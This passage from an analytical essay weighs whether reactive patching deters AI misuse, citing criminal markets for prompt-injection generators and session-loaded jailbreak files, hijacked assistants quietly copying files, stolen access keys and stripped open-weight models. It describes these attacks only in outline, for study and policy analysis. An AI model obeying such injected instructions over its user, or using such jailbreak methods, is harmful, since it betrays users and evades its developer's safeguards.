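| Expected number of payouts | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Income at $500 per payout | $150 | $3,750 |
| Return on attack | 1 | 25 |

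The criminal only breaks even in the first case, but the return is 25 times higher in the second, even though the attack is no better and the models are no weaker. If half as many assistants obeyed, the return would still be 12.5 times the break-even level. Developers would have to cut the share that obey from 0.6% to about one in 4,200 to bring the criminal back to breaking even.

Today's small losses therefore don't prove that patching works. They may be small mostly because assistants can do little that is valuable to criminals, who have easier ways to make money. The evidence for this is fairly good, since security companies that watch criminals see little regular use of these attacks, though they would also miss the quietest ones.

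### Tools for sale

In July 2026, Proofpoint reported that criminals were advertising tools that generate prompt injections for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. Calendar invitations are particularly worrying because some calendars add them automatically, so an assistant may read one before its user has accepted it.

These tools make attacks easier to find and deliver, and they let people with little skill try one. But an advertisement doesn't prove that a tool works, since the seller earns the subscription either way. Proofpoint doubted that an assistant would read the text one tool had hidden in a PDF, and had not seen criminals use these methods regularly or on a large scale. Check Point describes a similar market, for chatbots built for crime such as WormGPT, that grew and then shrank as buyers found the products weak.

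Check Point also reports that criminals sell jailbreaks as files that a programming assistant reads at the start of every session. Someone who breached Mexican government agencies used such a file, so they did not need a new jailbreak each time. Single-message jailbreaks have become less dependable because developers patch them and ban accounts quickly. Patching seems to have made single-message jailbreaks take more effort and encouraged attackers to use files instead.

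A developer could use the market to test whether patching raises sellers' costs, by renting a tool, running its attacks on the latest model every month and publishing the share that succeed. If each patch stopped the attacks for months, the sellers would have to spend more to keep their customers. If the success rate recovered within days, patching would be doing little to raise their costs.

### What leaves no trace

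How much a developer can learn depends on who is in a position to notice the attack.

| Attack | Who might notice | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked assistant makes a payment | The user, the bank or the developer | Patch the assistant, and perhaps recover the money |
| Hijacked assistant quietly copies a file | Someone who checks its records | Patch the assistant, but not recover the information |
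| User jailbreaks a hosted model | The developer, if its monitoring recognises the harm | Ban the user and improve the safeguards |
| User jailbreaks a downloaded model | Possibly nobody | Improve later models |

A hijacked assistant usually leaves a record of its actions, so a company can check those actions against the user's request. This is harder when the assistant also completes the user's task, as it did in more than half of the successful attacks that Chen and colleagues examined.

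A jailbreaker who gets dangerous help has no reason to report it, unlike someone who receives spam. Victims may not be able to report the misuse either. In most of the AI-assisted intrusions that Check Point studied, the attackers' own mistakes or the AI company's monitoring revealed the use of AI, which the victims had not detected.

Criminals can also hide behind other people's accounts. Anthropic found that one group stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The AI developer could mistake that activity for a legitimate customer's.

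Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where even the developer can't see their messages. Users can also remove the model's safeguards without risking a ban. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall the old one or make anyone replace it.

Ordinary criminals running their own models may so far be a smaller problem than it sounds. Check Point says that those who tried found the models less capable and more prone to mistakes than commercial ones, and needed expensive hardware to run them. Most went back to commercial services. The Gentlemen, a ransomware group with more than 330 published victims by May 2026, discussed running a model on stolen data but admitted it didn't know how.

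However, much of this evidence comes from criminals' own discussions. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026), the more capable attackers leave far fewer traces in open forums. Anthropic also found a Chinese military researcher who had connected targeting software to a model on a private network, but it could see this only because the researcher also used Claude.

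Better monitoring of commercial models could push some attackers towards models that nobody monitors. Recorded misuse would then fall even if actual misuse did not. This is a reason to judge a developer's safeguards by tests as well as by the number of attacks the developer detects. Monitoring may still reduce harm by forcing some attackers to use weaker models.

### When there may be no next round

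Learning from attacks works only if the losses are bearable until a fix arrives, as they can be with small frauds. If the bookshop loses a few vouchers, it can cover the loss from its profits, study what happened and change the assistant. It could learn a lot from a hundred such losses.

A biological attack could kill many people before anybody understood how a model had contributed, and by the time the developer patched the model, the attacker might need no further help. Barth and colleagues excluded this kind of loss from their case for reactive defence.

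A record without catastrophes also says little about how likely one is. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year.

| Chance of a catastrophe each year | Chance of ten years without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% |

Ten quiet years are likely in all three cases, so they would barely help us tell the cases apart. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below one in 1,000, we would need about 3,000 quiet years with the same models and attackers.

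The best reply is that developers can learn from less serious events. A technique that a hobbyist uses to get rude jokes might also work on questions about weapons, so blocking it early could prevent something much worse. Failed attempts are useful too. Within hours of the rocket test in Yemen, the group returned to Claude to find out what had gone wrong, and its activity helped Anthropic improve its safeguards. Developers can also hire experts to attack a model before its release.

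This reply works best when dangerous attacks resemble harmless ones and the developer notices the harmless ones first, but neither is certain. A careful attacker may save a new technique for a single use, and a more capable model may give dangerous help that no earlier model could. Anthropic put lighter biological safeguards on some of its 2025 models because tests showed that those models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user. It made this judgement before any disaster, and a developer has to make it again for each more capable model.

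The judgement is hardest to correct for an open-weight model. If testers discover after its release that it can help someone make a weapon, the developer can't fix the copies people have downloaded, even if no one has been harmed yet.
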